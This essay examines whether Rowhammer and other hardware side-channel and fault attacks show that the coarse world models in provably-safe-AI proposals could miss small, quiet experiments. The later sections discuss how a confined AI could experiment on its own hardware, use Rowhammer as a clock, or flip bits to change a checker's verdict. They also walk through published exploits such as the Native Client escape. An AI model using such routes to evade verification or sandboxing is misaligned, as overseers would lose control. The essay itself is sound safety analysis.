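# Hardware side-channel and fault attacks as evidence about experiments on unmodeled physics

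## Physics that digital descriptions leave out, and what counts as an experiment on it

Side-channel attacks and fault attacks read or change the data in a computer through its physics, even if its software has no bugs. A *side channel* is a physical by-product of computing, such as power draw or sound, that reveals what the machine computes. In a *fault attack*, the attacker disturbs a device, for instance with heat or a dip in its supply voltage, so that it makes an error the attacker can use. Researchers have published both kinds of attack since the 1990s.

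Some safety arguments rely on checking a proposed action against a model of the world and allowing it if the model predicts no harm. Proposals to verify the plans of AI systems before they act take this approach. In practice the model has to be a *coarse model*, one that tracks large-scale quantities and omits finer physical detail. A coarse model *registers* an experiment if the experiment visibly changes a quantity the model tracks. Side-channel and fault attacks bear on whether someone could learn to exploit the omitted detail through experiments too small, cheap or quiet to register. Computers are a good test case because engineers describe them with a model that omits nearly all of their physics, and attackers have had decades to work on what it omits.

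### How voltages become bits

That model is the *digital abstraction*, which describes a computer as bits and instructions and leaves out voltages, fields, heat and timing. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* (2017), the text of an undergraduate course, motivates it with a design that fails. The design represents the brightness of each point in a picture as a voltage between 0 and 1 volt, and passes that voltage through a chain of copying and inverting circuits. Each circuit adds a small error. Later circuits cannot detect and remove the error, because a slightly wrong voltage is also the correct voltage for a slightly different picture. The errors therefore accumulate, and the picture gets blurrier as the system grows.

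Digital circuits avoid this by giving up almost all of the possible values. Low voltages count as 0, high voltages count as 1, and between them lies a "forbidden zone" in which a circuit may do anything at all. Outputs also have to meet a stricter standard than inputs, which takes four thresholds:

$$V_{OL} < V_{IL} < V_{IH} < V_{OH}$$

A circuit that sends a 0 must keep its output at or below $V_{OL}$, while the circuit that receives it must accept anything up to $V_{IL}$ as a 0. For a 1, the sender must reach at least $V_{OH}$ and the receiver must accept anything from $V_{IH}$ up. In the course's worked example, an inverter (a circuit that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0), the four values are 0.5, 1, 3 and 3.5 volts. The half-volt gaps at either end are the noise margins. If a neighbouring circuit sends a 0 at 0.4 volts and the wire picks up another 0.3, the inverter receives 0.7 volts, still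 treats it as a 0, and sends out a clean 1 at 3.5 volts or more. The error has gone. (This only works with components that amplify: somewhere in the middle of the range, a small change of input has to produce a larger change of output.)

The guarantee holds only if the inputs are valid, the circuit has had time to settle, and the noise stays within the margins. MIT OpenCourseWare lists several sources of noise, including resistance in the wires, electrical coupling between neighbouring conductors, changing currents, manufacturing variation, heat, and outside fields. Engineers predict how large the noise will be and set the margins accordingly. But much of the noise comes from the circuit's own activity, and fault attacks exploit the fact that a prediction that holds for ordinary activity may not hold for activity chosen because it is extreme.

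Side channels come from detail that the thresholds discard, such as the difference between voltages of 0.1 and 0.4, which represent the same bit. According to the same course text, engineers can build circuits that use almost no power as long as none of the encoded information changes. The power draw of such a circuit therefore reveals when its information changes.

### What software takes for granted, and three ways to break it

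Programmers rely on the abstraction and assume that a read changes nothing and that a write changes only the data at its target address. *RowHammer* (2019) calls these two properties invariants that memory should provide. Berger and Naseredini (2026), in *Mechanised operational semantics of Rowhammer*, describe them as a core assumption in the usual mathematical definitions of programming languages.

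The digital description of memory rests on a physical claim that memory cells are independent of one another. Main memory (DRAM) holds each bit as charge in a tiny capacitor behind a transistor switch. The charge leaks away, so the machine has to refresh every cell, by default every 64 milliseconds, or every 32 in the newer DDR5 type (Heckel, Sayadi and colleagues, *FLIPPYRAM*, 2026). All the switches in a row share one control wire, so reading a single bit opens the whole row, which is very close to the next row's capacitors. Manufacturers have to engineer the cells to be independent, and they have not quite succeeded. In the effect called Rowhammer, rapid repeated access to one row causes *bit flips* in its neighbours, where a stored 0 becomes 1, or the reverse, though nothing wrote to it.

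Programmers and operators also assume that information leaves a machine only through its declared outputs, such as the screen and the network port. An *air gap*, the precaution of separating a computer from every network, relies on this assumption.

A password check can illustrate a side channel. Suppose the check compares a guess with the password letter by letter and stops at the first mismatch. Its declared output is only "accepted" or "rejected", but a rejection takes slightly longer when more of the opening letters are right. There are about 209 billion possible passwords of eight lower-case letters, but someone who can reliably measure these timing differences can find the password one letter at a time, with at most 26 guesses per letter, or 208 in all. Lecture slides from Radboud University introduce timing attacks with the example of TENEX, an early operating system whose response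 times let attackers guess passwords.

In a *covert channel*, software deliberately produces a physical effect to send data by a route not meant for communication. *Seeds of SEED* (2021) gives an example that uses a processor's power states. A malicious program that has access to a secret, but no permission to send it anywhere, keeps the processor working to signal a 1 and lets it sleep to signal a 0. An accomplice reads the bits by monitoring the power supply. If the accomplice instead monitors an innocent user's machine, the same power supply is a side channel. The physics is the same in both cases, and *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (2023) distinguishes them by whether the sender colludes with the receiver or is the victim.

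*Using Memory Errors to Attack a Virtual Machine* (Govindavajhala and Appel, 2003) describes a fault attack on Java. Java programs from untrusted sources run safely because a checker first establishes that they never confuse one type of data with another, and logicians have proved that this check is sound. The paper points out that all such proofs assume the computer executes its instructions faithfully. Govindavajhala and Appel wrote a program that legitimately passed the check and then waited for a memory error. A single wrong bit anywhere in the program's data gave it about a 70% chance of taking control of the Java system. Cosmic rays could cause such errors, but heating the memory to 100 °C produced them sooner. Lemos (2003) reported for CNET that the heat source was a lamp.

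### Two meanings of "unmodeled"

*Unmodeled physics* means physical effects that a given safety argument leaves out. An effect can be missing because science does not know it, or because the people who built the model left it out even though physicists know it well. Almost every hardware attack exploits an effect of the second kind.

seL4 is one of the clearest examples. It is an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls all the others) whose developers have proved mathematically that its code meets its specification. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions the proofs depend on. The hardware must work as the formal model predicts, must not be tampered with, and must stay within its operating conditions. The proof that secrets do not leak also assumes that the model captures every relevant channel of information, and the developers write of this assumption, "We know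 this not to be the case." The proof remains valid, but it covers only the channels in the model, which include storage inside the kernel but not timing.

*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) addresses timing and excludes temperature, power draw and electromagnetic emissions, on the grounds that these generally require physical access or at least proximity. This scope is sensible, but it relies on a claim about where attackers can be. Physics alone cannot settle that claim, and a single experiment from further away could weaken it.

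Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues (2011), who work on attacks that use power measurements, attribute omissions like these, which ignorance of physics does not explain, to the division of labour. Algorithm designers, programmers and hardware engineers each make assumptions about the layers the others build, and these assumptions may not match what those layers do.

The two meanings can overlap, as they do with Rowhammer. Attackers have exploited it since 2015. Yet for the variant in which an attacker hammers the rows on both sides of a target, the best device-level model predicted that bits would flip from 1 to 0 and that flips from 0 to 1 would be suppressed, while real chips show both. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) removed the discrepancy with simulations in which the control wires of the two hammered rows lie at different distances from the target cell and the charge traps (defects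 in the silicon that catch and release electrons) are unevenly distributed. This explanation required no new law of nature. But for more than a decade people relied on measurements of real chips to use an effect whose direction the models got partly wrong, so using an effect evidently doesn't require a correct theory of it.

These attacks can show how much effort it takes to exploit known physics that a description omits. They are much weaker evidence about finding physics that nobody knows, since every one of these attackers could start from a textbook on electronics. Omitting known physics is probably the more common weakness of a coarse model, though, because the model has to leave out most of it to be usable.

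### Experiments, and their three stages

An *experiment* here is an intervention plus an observation that reveals how a device departs from its description. Examples include typing a guess and timing the rejection, and warming a memory chip and checking whether its stored values have changed.

An experiment requires both acting on a machine and observing the result. *HammerSim* (2026) notes that ordinary programs under normal workloads have accidentally caused Rowhammer bit flips, but if nobody looks, an accidental flip is just a malfunction. An eavesdropper who records the hum of a machine that someone else is running observes the machine without acting on it. The eavesdropper can usually interpret the recording only because of earlier experiments, perhaps on a different machine.

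For that reason it helps to split experimentation into *discovery* (finding an effect), *characterisation* (measuring it on a particular device) and *use* (exploiting it). Different people can do each, as happened with Rowhammer. Mutlu (2023) recalls in *Retrospective* that people in the memory industry knew of the problem in 2012. Mutlu's group then measured it across many chips and published in 2014, and Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for security flaws, produced the first exploit a year later.

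European certifiers of smart cards already make a similar split. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a rating scheme from the EU's cybersecurity agency, assigns points to an attack according to how hard it is. It scores "identification", which is devising an attack and demonstrating it, separately from "exploitation", which is repeating it on another copy of the card. Certifiers assume that a different attacker repeats the attack, using a step-by-step script from the first, so exploitation sometimes takes less time and skill. If identification exposes a master key that all the cards share, exploitation earns no points because no work remains. The certifiers also set a date from which the score no longer includes the effort of inventing a new type of attack.

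So an effect often needs to be discovered only once, and the discovery may happen on hardware unrelated to the eventual target. Whether its characterisation also carries over depends on the effect. A secret common to every copy carries over completely. Rowhammer flips carry over badly. The hardware tests in *HammerSim* found them very unevenly spread, with some regions of memory far more vulnerable than others, so an attacker has good reason to measure the specific module under attack. This matters because a safety model can register only the stages of an attack that take place within its reach.

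### Six questions for every case

Six questions make cases as different as a lamp and a laboratory microscope comparable. ENISA has worked-out scales for most of them.

| Question | What it asks | Scale in the ENISA scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Which instruments or software did the experiment need? | Standard, specialised, bespoke |
| Cost | How much money did it take? | Equipment price only: up to €10,000, €10,000 to €200,000, above €200,000 |
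| Duration | How long did it last? | Steps at an hour, a day, a week and a month; exceptionally, four months |
| Number of devices | How many copies did it use up or examine? | Steps at 10, 30 and 100 |
| Access | Remote code, nearby, touching, or an opened chip? | Effort to remove the chip's package: low, medium, high |
| Visible trace | What could an operator, a log or a coarse model pick up? | None |

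The ENISA prices are purchase prices for instruments and don't measure the cost of an attack, since a university laboratory may already own the instrument. ENISA also rates expertise and inside knowledge of the product, but these matter less if the concern is a capable experimenter.

The "None" in the last row has a simple explanation. The scheme supposes that attackers have bought or otherwise obtained the cards and can study them for as long as they like, so nobody is there to notice. For experiments that a safety model is supposed to catch, visibility is the most important of the six. (A "visible trace" is any sign that an experiment leaves behind. On its own, *trace* has a technical meaning in this field: one recording of a physical quantity, such as supply current, during one run of a computation.)

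Whether an attack is visible depends on what the system has been set up to record. *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (Herrmann, Draissi and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary software integrity checks cannot reliably detect Rowhammer corruption. Many servers, however, have memory with an *error-correcting code* (ECC), extra stored bits that let the memory detect and repair some bit flips, and can log the errors. An attacker can get past ECC by carefully choosing several flips to cause at once, but the search for suitable flips itself causes errors that the memory detects, which makes this characterisation easier to notice than the exploit it prepares.

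The attack with the lamp left a cruder kind of trace, since a bit flip in the wrong place crashes the machine. When Govindavajhala and Appel flipped random bits in the memory of a computer running IBM's version of Java, their figures implied a 71% chance that the program would take control before anything crashed. They then had the program use only the flips it had first confirmed were safe to exploit. It succeeded on a smaller share of errors, so the attack took longer, but its chance of taking control before a crash rose to about 94%.

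## Three views on whether such experiments would be noticed

The best-developed proposal for checking an AI's plans against a model is *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (December 2022), by David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who publishes online as davidad. People and AI systems would first build a formal model of the world from existing science and specify in the model's language which outcomes count as catastrophes. A powerful AI would then search for a plan. Nobody would act on the plan until a checking program had confirmed a proof that, within the model, the plan very probably avoids those outcomes. *Provably safe systems* (2023) proposes much the same requirement, because checking a proof takes little computation and works even if nobody understands or trusts the AI that wrote it. The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) covers the wider family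 of such schemes.

Whether a proof of this kind holds for the world as well as the model depends on what the model leaves out, and people disagree about how much hardware attacks matter here. Some think a coarse model can still be good enough. Others think Rowhammer and similar attacks reveal a flaw in the scheme, and at least one engineer thinks the attacks are too impractical to reveal much.

### What the model has to get right

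Dalrymple does not expect scientists to settle on one model. His scheme uses infra-Bayesianism, a way of reasoning with a whole set of probability models at once, and it judges a plan by whichever model looks worst for it. In simplified form, a plan $\pi$ passes if

$$\max_{m \in M} P_m(\text{catastrophe} \mid \pi) \le \varepsilon$$

where $M$ is the set of models and $\varepsilon$ is the risk that people are willing to accept. A reader who summarised the plan under Dalrymple's post described the hope behind this: if a plan conceals something harmful, the harm will appear among the high-level quantities of at least one model in the set, and the plan will fail.

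That only works if somebody put such a model in the set. In a long explanation of the plan published in April 2023, Kolly and Segerie concede that the method helps with known uncertainties but not with facts nobody has considered. For example, if reading memory changes nothing in every model in the set, none of them will predict Rowhammer, however many there are.

The Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis is the assumption that a good enough model is possible. In Dalrymple's version, it is feasible to train a model that a group of people fully understands and that "specifies enough critical dynamics accurately enough" to get humanity through the period of acute risk from AI. Like other critics of similar proposals, Dalrymple once objected that a map is not the territory, but he now finds it plausible that people can make good enough maps.

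Dalrymple lists three further hypotheses, about specifying catastrophes, checking plans and limiting plans in time. He argues that if any of the four is false, people would find out before deployment, and the attempt would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". Missing physics is a problem for that argument because the attempt flops only if the proof fails. If the model omits the effect that makes a plan dangerous, the proof succeeds, and probably more easily than it should.

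Nobody has built the full model. Dalrymple took the idea to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, where it became a programme called Safeguarded AI. Ammann recalls in *Safeguarded AI* that the original thesis of early 2024 aimed to show that advanced AI could deliver economic benefits in safety-critical domains. The programme changed course in November 2025 because, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general AI systems had improved so quickly that it made more sense to broaden the mathematical toolkit than to fund specialised AI systems to use it. ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed a general-purpose workflow, and its *Safeguarded AI* page now describes a focus on mathematical tools and cybersecurity.

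Nora Ammann now directs the programme, and Dalrymple is its technical adviser. In January 2026, Mint reported, Dalrymple told *The Guardian* that the science needed to rely on advanced AI systems was unlikely to arrive in time, and that controlling and mitigating the downsides was the next best thing. The argument below therefore concerns an ambitious design. But the programme's move to cybersecurity makes the question about hardware more pressing, because proofs about software, like seL4's, depend on the hardware.

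### Why a coarse model might be enough

Leaving out detail need not make a model unsafe. Kolly and Segerie pass on an example of Dalrymple's: someone with no deep understanding of music can still protect their hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. One coarse quantity limits the harm from every possible piece of music. (Rowhammer is less obliging. No limit on a memory chip's temperature or total power would do the same job, because the flips depend on which rows a program reads and how fast.)

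Kolly and Segerie argue that an AI that has passed the check will be very cautious, and so is unlikely to run risky physics experiments. For example, the check would stop a plan that risked interfering with experiments at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, even though nobody has a unified theory of physics. They conclude that the model needs to cover only quantum chemistry (the behaviour of electrons in atoms and molecules) and the levels above it.

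CERN's largest accelerator is a ring 27 kilometres around, and any useful model of the world would contain it. The argument that such experiments would be noticed seems about right for particle physics, because probing smaller distances takes higher energies, which generally take large machines. It doesn't apply to experiments that need only small apparatus, and every computer already contains the apparatus for Rowhammer.

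Taken literally, "quantum chemistry and higher levels" includes the charges and fields that hardware attacks use, so these attacks happen at a level the model was meant to cover. But the model can't cover that level everywhere. Kolly and Segerie acknowledge that simulating even one room from the molecular level is infeasible. A commenter with years of experience in quantum chemistry simulation added that simulating a cube of material one nanometre on a side can take days on hundreds of processor cores, and a single memory cell is far bigger.

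The model would therefore add fine detail only where the situation requires it. In Kolly and Segerie's example, if a robot is doing a chemistry experiment in a room, the model must include the laws of chemistry to rule out an explosion. Without the experiment, it generally doesn't need microscopic detail. Similarly, AI agents with narrow tasks would train in simulators that cover a small part of the world at higher resolution.

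The model can detect an experiment only if the coarse level tracks some sign of it. Flasks and reagents would probably be enough, but a program that repeatedly reads the same two rows of memory looks like ordinary computing at that level.

Dalrymple has a separate reason for not worrying much about physics that nobody knows yet. His intuition is that an AI could find few gaps to exploit in the best current theory from existing data alone, and that these data mostly can't settle the open questions of physics, however much computing power the AI uses. If he is right, an AI has to run experiments to discover new physics, so a check that stops the experiments also stops the discovery. This is a good argument about unknown physics, but it doesn't apply to physics that is in the textbooks and missing only from the model.

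### Keeping physics out of the computation

The check covers the plan an AI proposes but not the computation that produces the plan, and an AI could in principle experiment on its own hardware while planning. Dalrymple's answer is deterministic execution, which he defends in *Side-channels*, a December 2022 forum post.

He accepts that computers leak information and that engineers can't entirely prevent it, but he argues that a deterministic AI can't use physics to learn about its surroundings. A deterministic program gives the same output for the same input on every machine that runs it correctly, so its output can't depend on the temperature of the room, the time of day, or anything else that isn't in the input. To make an AI deterministic, a laboratory would deny it a clock, network access and any source of randomness, and would use error-correcting memory. Blockchains already run programs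 deterministically, because many computers have to agree on the result.

Several commenters doubted that a laboratory could manage it. One pointed out that even a program that runs without error reveals something about its machine. For example, if eight processor cores each add up an eighth of a long list, the rounding errors in the total depend on how the machine split the work. Dalrymple thought that most such conventions are so natural that they reveal little, and the commenter replied that small clues add up.

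β-redex, another commenter, brought up Spectre, a family of attacks in which a confined program can infer secrets from side effects of the processor's guesses about what to do next. Dalrymple replied that these attacks need a clock or a substitute for one, which a deterministic sandbox doesn't provide. A follow-up comment suggested that Rowhammer might be the substitute, because it depends on the speed of access. The program could insert an instruction between accesses, see how long it now takes to flip a bit, and work out how long the instruction took. The commenter didn't claim that this particular trick would work, only that nobody could be confident of ruling out every trick like it.

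The thread's most concrete exchange began with a list of ways real machines have failed to behave like mathematical functions: cosmic rays, processor bugs, heat, and the charge levels in memory cells. Dalrymple answered that memory in large computing clusters has between 0.2 and 20 faults per billion device-hours, and that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took roughly 1 to 3 million device-hours. Multiplying these gives between 0.0002 and 0.06 expected faults in the whole run, so an AI inside it would probably see none. Even if it saw a few, they would be about as random as anything can be.

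This looks sound as an estimate of accidental errors for a run of that size. The expected number for a run a hundred times larger would be between 0.02 and 6. But a program that hammers memory can cause errors itself, and Dalrymple's argument assumes that the machine computes the function correctly.

He was ready to "bet the farm" that an AI built for a specific task could not learn any virology this way. That claim is also narrower than the scheme needs. The bet seems safe, because a memory chip holds no information about viruses unless somebody stores it there. But the chip's behaviour does carry information about which of its cells are weak, which is what a hardware attacker wants to know.

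Dalrymple (2025) would also control the hardware physically. In *flexHEG*, a talk about chips that enforce rules on what may run on them, he says that developers can already make software free of exploitable bugs, but he calls securing hardware against electromagnetic and physical attack "less clearly possible". In his design, sensors around the processor monitor for thermal, mechanical and electrical intrusion, ultrasonic and electromagnetic noise masks whatever leaks out, and the processor disables itself if someone tampers with it. He thinks engineers should be able to list every way for information to escape, because every volume has a surface and signals weaken with distance.

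It is reasonable to hope that such experiments would be noticed when their signals cross the surface, but a program that flips bits in the memory next to its own never crosses it.

### Rejecting whatever the model can't clear

A more general defence is that the model doesn't have to describe how an attack works in order to stop it. A commenter on Kolly and Segerie's post gave the modest example of wanting a screen that reliably shows which program is running on a computer. The commenter asked whether the model would have to include every zero-day (a flaw that the system's makers haven't yet found), or whether it would output "maybe a zero-day" whenever a plan went outside what it covers.

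Another reader replied that the second was closer to the idea. Training would penalise any action that the model couldn't clear with high confidence, so the AI would learn to propose simple actions that are easy to verify. This reverses the burden of proof and would probably stop many such experiments. For example, an AI that asked for a laser and a bare chip would not get them.

This depends on the model assigning uncertainty in the right places. A purely digital model of memory assigns none to the effects of reading a row, so it rates the hammering program as certainly safe. People who know about Rowhammer can add the uncertainty by hand, but then the model either rules out many ordinary programs or includes enough physics to distinguish them from the harmful ones. The plan's usefulness is already disputed. One critic under the same post found it implausible that anyone could run even a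 robot factory that is provably safe by this method, and thought an AI had to manage at least that much to be useful.

### The argument from hardware attacks

Put together, the worry about hardware has four premises:

1. The model stops at some level of detail, at least in most places.
2. Serious harm can run through physics below that level.
3. Causing the harm on purpose takes knowledge that comes from experiments on real devices.
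4. Those experiments can be too small, cheap or quiet to register.

If all four hold, a checker can correctly prove that a plan is safe in the model even though the plan includes learning how to do harm outside the model.

Parts of this argument appear in the forum discussions. It is common ground that the model has to stop at some level of detail, and Kolly and Segerie say so about the room full of molecules. The idea that harm can happen through processes a proof does not cover comes up in the comments on Critch (2022), *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. Critch imagined a future internet that is "way more secure" and can shut down computers running rogue AIs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, asked whether this meant that AIs had rewritten the systems to be formally unhackable, even allowing for hardware vulnerabilities like Rowhammer that break the chip's logical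 rules. He posed this as a pointed question and did not develop it into an argument. In the thread under *Side-channels*, the commenter who listed processor bugs and memory charge went further, writing that a single exploitable bug could be enough, but granted that learning much about the outside world through such channels would be extremely difficult.

Some support for this view comes from its opponents. *Provably safe systems* argues that malicious AIs will very likely find and exploit vulnerabilities where no proof of safety exists. By that reasoning, physics that a proof doesn't cover is open to exploitation. Dalrymple's view that existing data can't settle the open questions of physics is in effect an argument that experiments are necessary.

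The need for experiments is less clear for known physics. Others have already published the discovery, so an AI may only have to characterise the specific device. If published measurements were enough on their own, the third premise would be false, but this should not reassure the model's designers, because there would be no experiment to notice.

The fourth premise gets the least attention in these discussions, although the conclusion depends heavily on it. The suggestion of using Rowhammer as a clock comes closest to addressing it, because the computation would be its own measuring instrument. Whether real experiments are that hard to notice is an empirical question.

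The harm also has to be large. One flipped bit or stolen key is not a catastrophe, so a model built to prevent catastrophes can ignore most of them. But it can't ignore a flipped bit in the computer that runs the checker, because that bit might switch the result between "approved" and "rejected".

### An engineer's case that the attacks prove little

A commenter called anonymousaisafety, who elsewhere mentions a career in hardware and software systems, wrote a long reply to Yudkowsky's question under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. The reply begins with the claim that dozens of hardware vulnerabilities exist mainly to pad the bibliographies of security researchers. It then lists the conditions an attacker needs before Rowhammer is of any use. The right-hand column below covers how each condition changes if the attacker is an AI that already runs code on the machine.

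| What the attacker needs, according to the comment | If an AI already runs code there |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the exact hardware | Easier, since it can probe from inside |
| Knowledge of the operating system and other software | Easier, for the same reason |
| Knowledge of which bit to flip and where it lies | Still takes characterisation |
| A target that runs the attacker's code | Already met |
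| Minutes to days without interruption | Depends on the operator |
| Memory that the hardware doesn't scan and repair quickly, and knowledge of any ECC | No easier, apart from working out the ECC |
| No redundancy, such as three computers that compare results and vote | No easier |
| A system that doesn't crash when bits flip | No easier |

The commenter has plenty of experience, and some of the examples are hard to answer. Three computers voting on a synchronised clock would defeat a Rowhammer attack unless the same bits flipped in separate machines at the same moment. In Nethammer, a variant that works over the network, the attacker runs no code on the target but can't choose which bits flip, so the effect resembles an unusually bad dose of radiation. A network switch that limits the rate of incoming traffic stops it. The commenter argues that engineers can already build effectively unhackable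 systems, which keep their program in read-only memory, accept no outside code, and have very few inputs and outputs.

The same commenter wrote elsewhere that eight years of Rowhammer research had produced no attacks in the wild, and that real attackers still leave infected USB drives for people to pick up. *Epistemology of Rowhammer Attacks* also reports no known attacks outside academia.

The success of attacks using USB drives can explain much of the absence of hardware attacks. Criminals use the easiest method that works, and while people still plug in strange drives, criminals have little reason to study memory chips. A scheme that proves its software correct blocks the easier methods, which gives an attacker more reason to target the hardware. Decades of ordinary crime are weak evidence about what attackers would do in that situation.

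The condition about running code matters most for AI. The commenter advises refusing arbitrary code, which is good advice for a satellite or a switch but much harder to follow on a computer meant for an AI to write and run programs. An AI that can only produce text or plans, on software it can't change, is in a weaker position because it chooses the data the processor works on but not the instructions.

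Keeping hardware details secret may also offer less protection than it used to. *AI Agents Can Defeat Security by Obscurity for Rowhammer Defenses* (2026) reports that AI agents can overcome Rowhammer defences that depend on secrecy about how they work.

The list is mostly about use, the last of the three stages of experimentation. But an attacker finds out several of its conditions beforehand, such as the hardware, the ECC and the position of the weak cells, so the list is also a rough inventory of the experiments that a Rowhammer attack requires. Those experiments could also cause a crash.

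### Where the views part

Whether such experiments would be noticed depends largely on whether a computation can be an experiment by itself. If an ordinary program can both disturb a device and read off the result, controlling laboratories does not prevent the experiment, and the argument from CERN does not apply. If the experimenter always needs a separate instrument, any plan must include obtaining one, and the model has a chance to detect that step.

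The chance of detecting such an experiment depends on the instrument it uses. A model that tracks money and goods would presumably detect an AI buying time on an electron microscope, but it might not detect a cheap radio receiver or a microphone in a phone that somebody already owns.

People also interpret the published attacks differently. A paper describes the version that finally worked, which may take minutes, and may include little about the months of failures and ruined devices that preceded it. Someone who thinks this hidden preparation is large will expect a coarse model to detect it. But an attacker who practises on a bought copy of the device, or inherits someone else's results, leaves no trace of that preparation near the target.

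Whether such experiments would be noticed also depends on what people record and whether the safety system reads it. In Kolly and Segerie's account, the policy at the top of Dalrymple's scheme doesn't necessarily have sensors. It writes specifications for narrower agents and receives abstract reports on whether they met their goals. Somebody would have to decide that a row of memory errors on one machine belongs in such a report.

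Finally, the model's builders can start with a coarse model and refine it. Kolly and Segerie describe a system for deciding which physical phenomenon to add next, and Steve Omohundro has proposed modelling the physics of memory. Once researchers have published an effect, the builders can try to include it, but they would still have to do so before an attacker used it and without making the model too slow to prove anything with.

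## Rowhammer, where the experiment is a program reading memory

Rowhammer is a good test of whether a computation can be an experiment by itself, because the program that disturbs the memory can also read the result.

### How opening one row drains its neighbours

The cells in a memory row share a control wire called the wordline. When a program reads any cell in the row, the memory raises the wordline's voltage, which connects every capacitor in the row to a strip of amplifiers called the row buffer. This step is an *activation*. Reading the charge destroys it, so the amplifiers immediately write it back. Further reads from the same row come from the buffer. Rows are grouped into banks, and each bank has only one buffer, so the memory has to close the first row by lowering its wordline's voltage before it can activate a second row in the same bank.

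A *refresh* is electrically the same operation as an activation, because activating a row also restores the charge in its cells. The memory controller (the circuit that sends commands to the memory) makes sure every row gets a refresh within each 64-millisecond window.

Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014), in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, found that repeatedly switching a row's wordline on and off makes some cells in nearby rows leak charge much faster than usual. If such a cell loses too much charge before its next refresh, it holds the wrong bit. The hammered row keeps its data because each activation restores the charge in its own cells.

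The paper offers three possible mechanisms. The changing voltage on one wordline may couple into the next and partly open the switches there. Stray conducting bridges may exist between cells, or the switching may drive energetic electrons into neighbouring rows. Kim and colleagues couldn't decide between these without examining the chips at the level of individual devices, but a control experiment did tie the errors to the wordline. Repeatedly reading from a row caused errors only when the row kept opening and closing, not when it stayed open.

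Whether hammering can outrun the refresh is a matter of arithmetic. A full cycle of opening and closing a row takes about 50 nanoseconds, so the number of activations that fit into one refresh window is at most

$$\frac{64\ \text{ms}}{50\ \text{ns}} = 1.28\ \text{million}$$

Kim and colleagues spaced their activations 55 nanoseconds apart and allowed for the time that refreshing takes up, which gives 1.14 million. The smallest number that caused an error in their tests was about 139,000. At full speed that takes

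$$139{,}000 \times 50\ \text{ns} \approx 7\ \text{ms}$$

That leaves time for roughly nine times as many activations as the attack needs.

The figure of 139,000 activations comes from one bank of one module. The researchers measured the threshold in only three modules, one bank each, so other memory in the sample may have been weaker still. They found the figure by slowing the activations until the errors stopped, so the activations were spread over the whole 64 milliseconds rather than packed into seven. A more direct measurement gives nearly the same answer. At full speed, errors disappeared from the worst module only when the researchers refreshed it every 8.2 milliseconds. Refreshing that often would take up 11% to 35% of a module's time, compared with 1.4% to 4.5% at the normal rate, so it was never an attractive fix.

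### What the industry knew, and what a test bench added

Memory makers have dealt with interference between cells since the Intel 1103, the first commercial DRAM chip, and they test chips for it before selling them. One production test in the literature, called "hammer", writes to each cell a thousand times and checks that the neighbours haven't changed. That is less than a hundredth of the 139,000 activations needed to flip a bit in the weakest bank, so a chip could pass the test and still be vulnerable.

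Intel filed several patent applications on the stronger effect in 2012, calling it "row hammer", but the first became public only in January 2014, when Kim and colleagues already had their paper under review. The effect had therefore been discovered at least twice, once in private. Anyone modeling computers from public documents in 2013 would very likely have left it out.

Kim and colleagues attached memory modules to eight FPGA boards (an FPGA is a chip that can be configured to act as almost any digital circuit), which gave them control over every command the memory received. The boards sat in a heat chamber, normally at 50 °C, and two ordinary computers ran the tests. They tested 129 DDR3 modules from three large manufacturers and found errors in 110. Every module made in 2012 or 2013 was affected, and most of the 19 without errors were among the oldest. In the worst module, about one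 cell in 1,700 was vulnerable, or some ten million cells.

Those cells would have been hard to predict. How fast a cell leaks when left alone is a poor guide to how easily hammering disturbs it. Kim and colleagues identified about a million of the leakiest cells in each of three modules and found that only 700, 220 and 19 of them were also vulnerable to hammering. An attacker can learn almost nothing about how a module behaves under attack from its behavior in ordinary use, and has to hammer it to find out. This supports the premise that causing the harm requires experiments on real devices.

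The experimenter's findings also stay true for a while. Over ten rounds of testing, about three quarters of the vulnerable cells failed every time. Finding all of them would take at least several days of continuous testing, but an attacker doesn't need them all.

Changing the memory's temperature from 50 °C to 30 °C or 70 °C changed the number of errors by at most about 15%, so tracking temperature would not help a safety model predict whether someone could attack the memory.

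Much of this did not require the test bench, because a program could do a cruder version of the same experiment. Kim and colleagues put a two-gigabyte module into ordinary computers and ran a short program that repeatedly read from memory. It caused between 16,000 and 23,000 bit flips on each of three Intel processors and 59 on an AMD processor, which read memory about half as fast. None of the program's instructions needs special privileges, although the researchers ran this test inside a memory-testing tool rather than under a normal operating system.

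On the bench the same module produced millions of errors, so the software version missed the great majority of weak cells, probably in large part because it was slower. The Intel machines made around 12 million memory accesses a second, or at most about 390,000 activations per row in each refresh window, a third of what the bench could do. That is still well above 139,000, and one useful flip can be enough for an attack.

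### From malfunction to attack

Kim and colleagues wrote that, with some engineering effort, someone could probably turn their program into an attack that took control of a machine, but they left that work to others. Within a year, Seaborn and Dullien (2015), writing for Google's Project Zero, had built two such attacks.

They first tested 29 laptops that happened to be available, and 15 produced bit flips. Eight of the laptops were the same model with memory from the same manufacturer, but only two of those eight produced flips. The test was short, and they warn that finding no flips doesn't show that a machine is safe. They also tested some desktop computers and saw no flips, possibly because ECC memory hid them.

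One of the two exploits escaped from Native Client, a Google sandbox for running untrusted machine code. Like the Java system that Govindavajhala and Appel attacked with a lamp, Native Client checks a program before running it and allows only instructions classified as safe. The attacking program passes this check legitimately, then hammers the memory that holds its own code until a flipped bit turns a safe instruction into an unsafe one. Native Client lets programs read their own code, so the attacker can see each flip and decide whether it is useful. The exploit could use 13% of the possible flips.

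This is close to what critics of safety proofs worry about. The checker's result was correct for the program it examined, but the program changed afterwards. This time the attack required no lamp or other equipment outside the computer.

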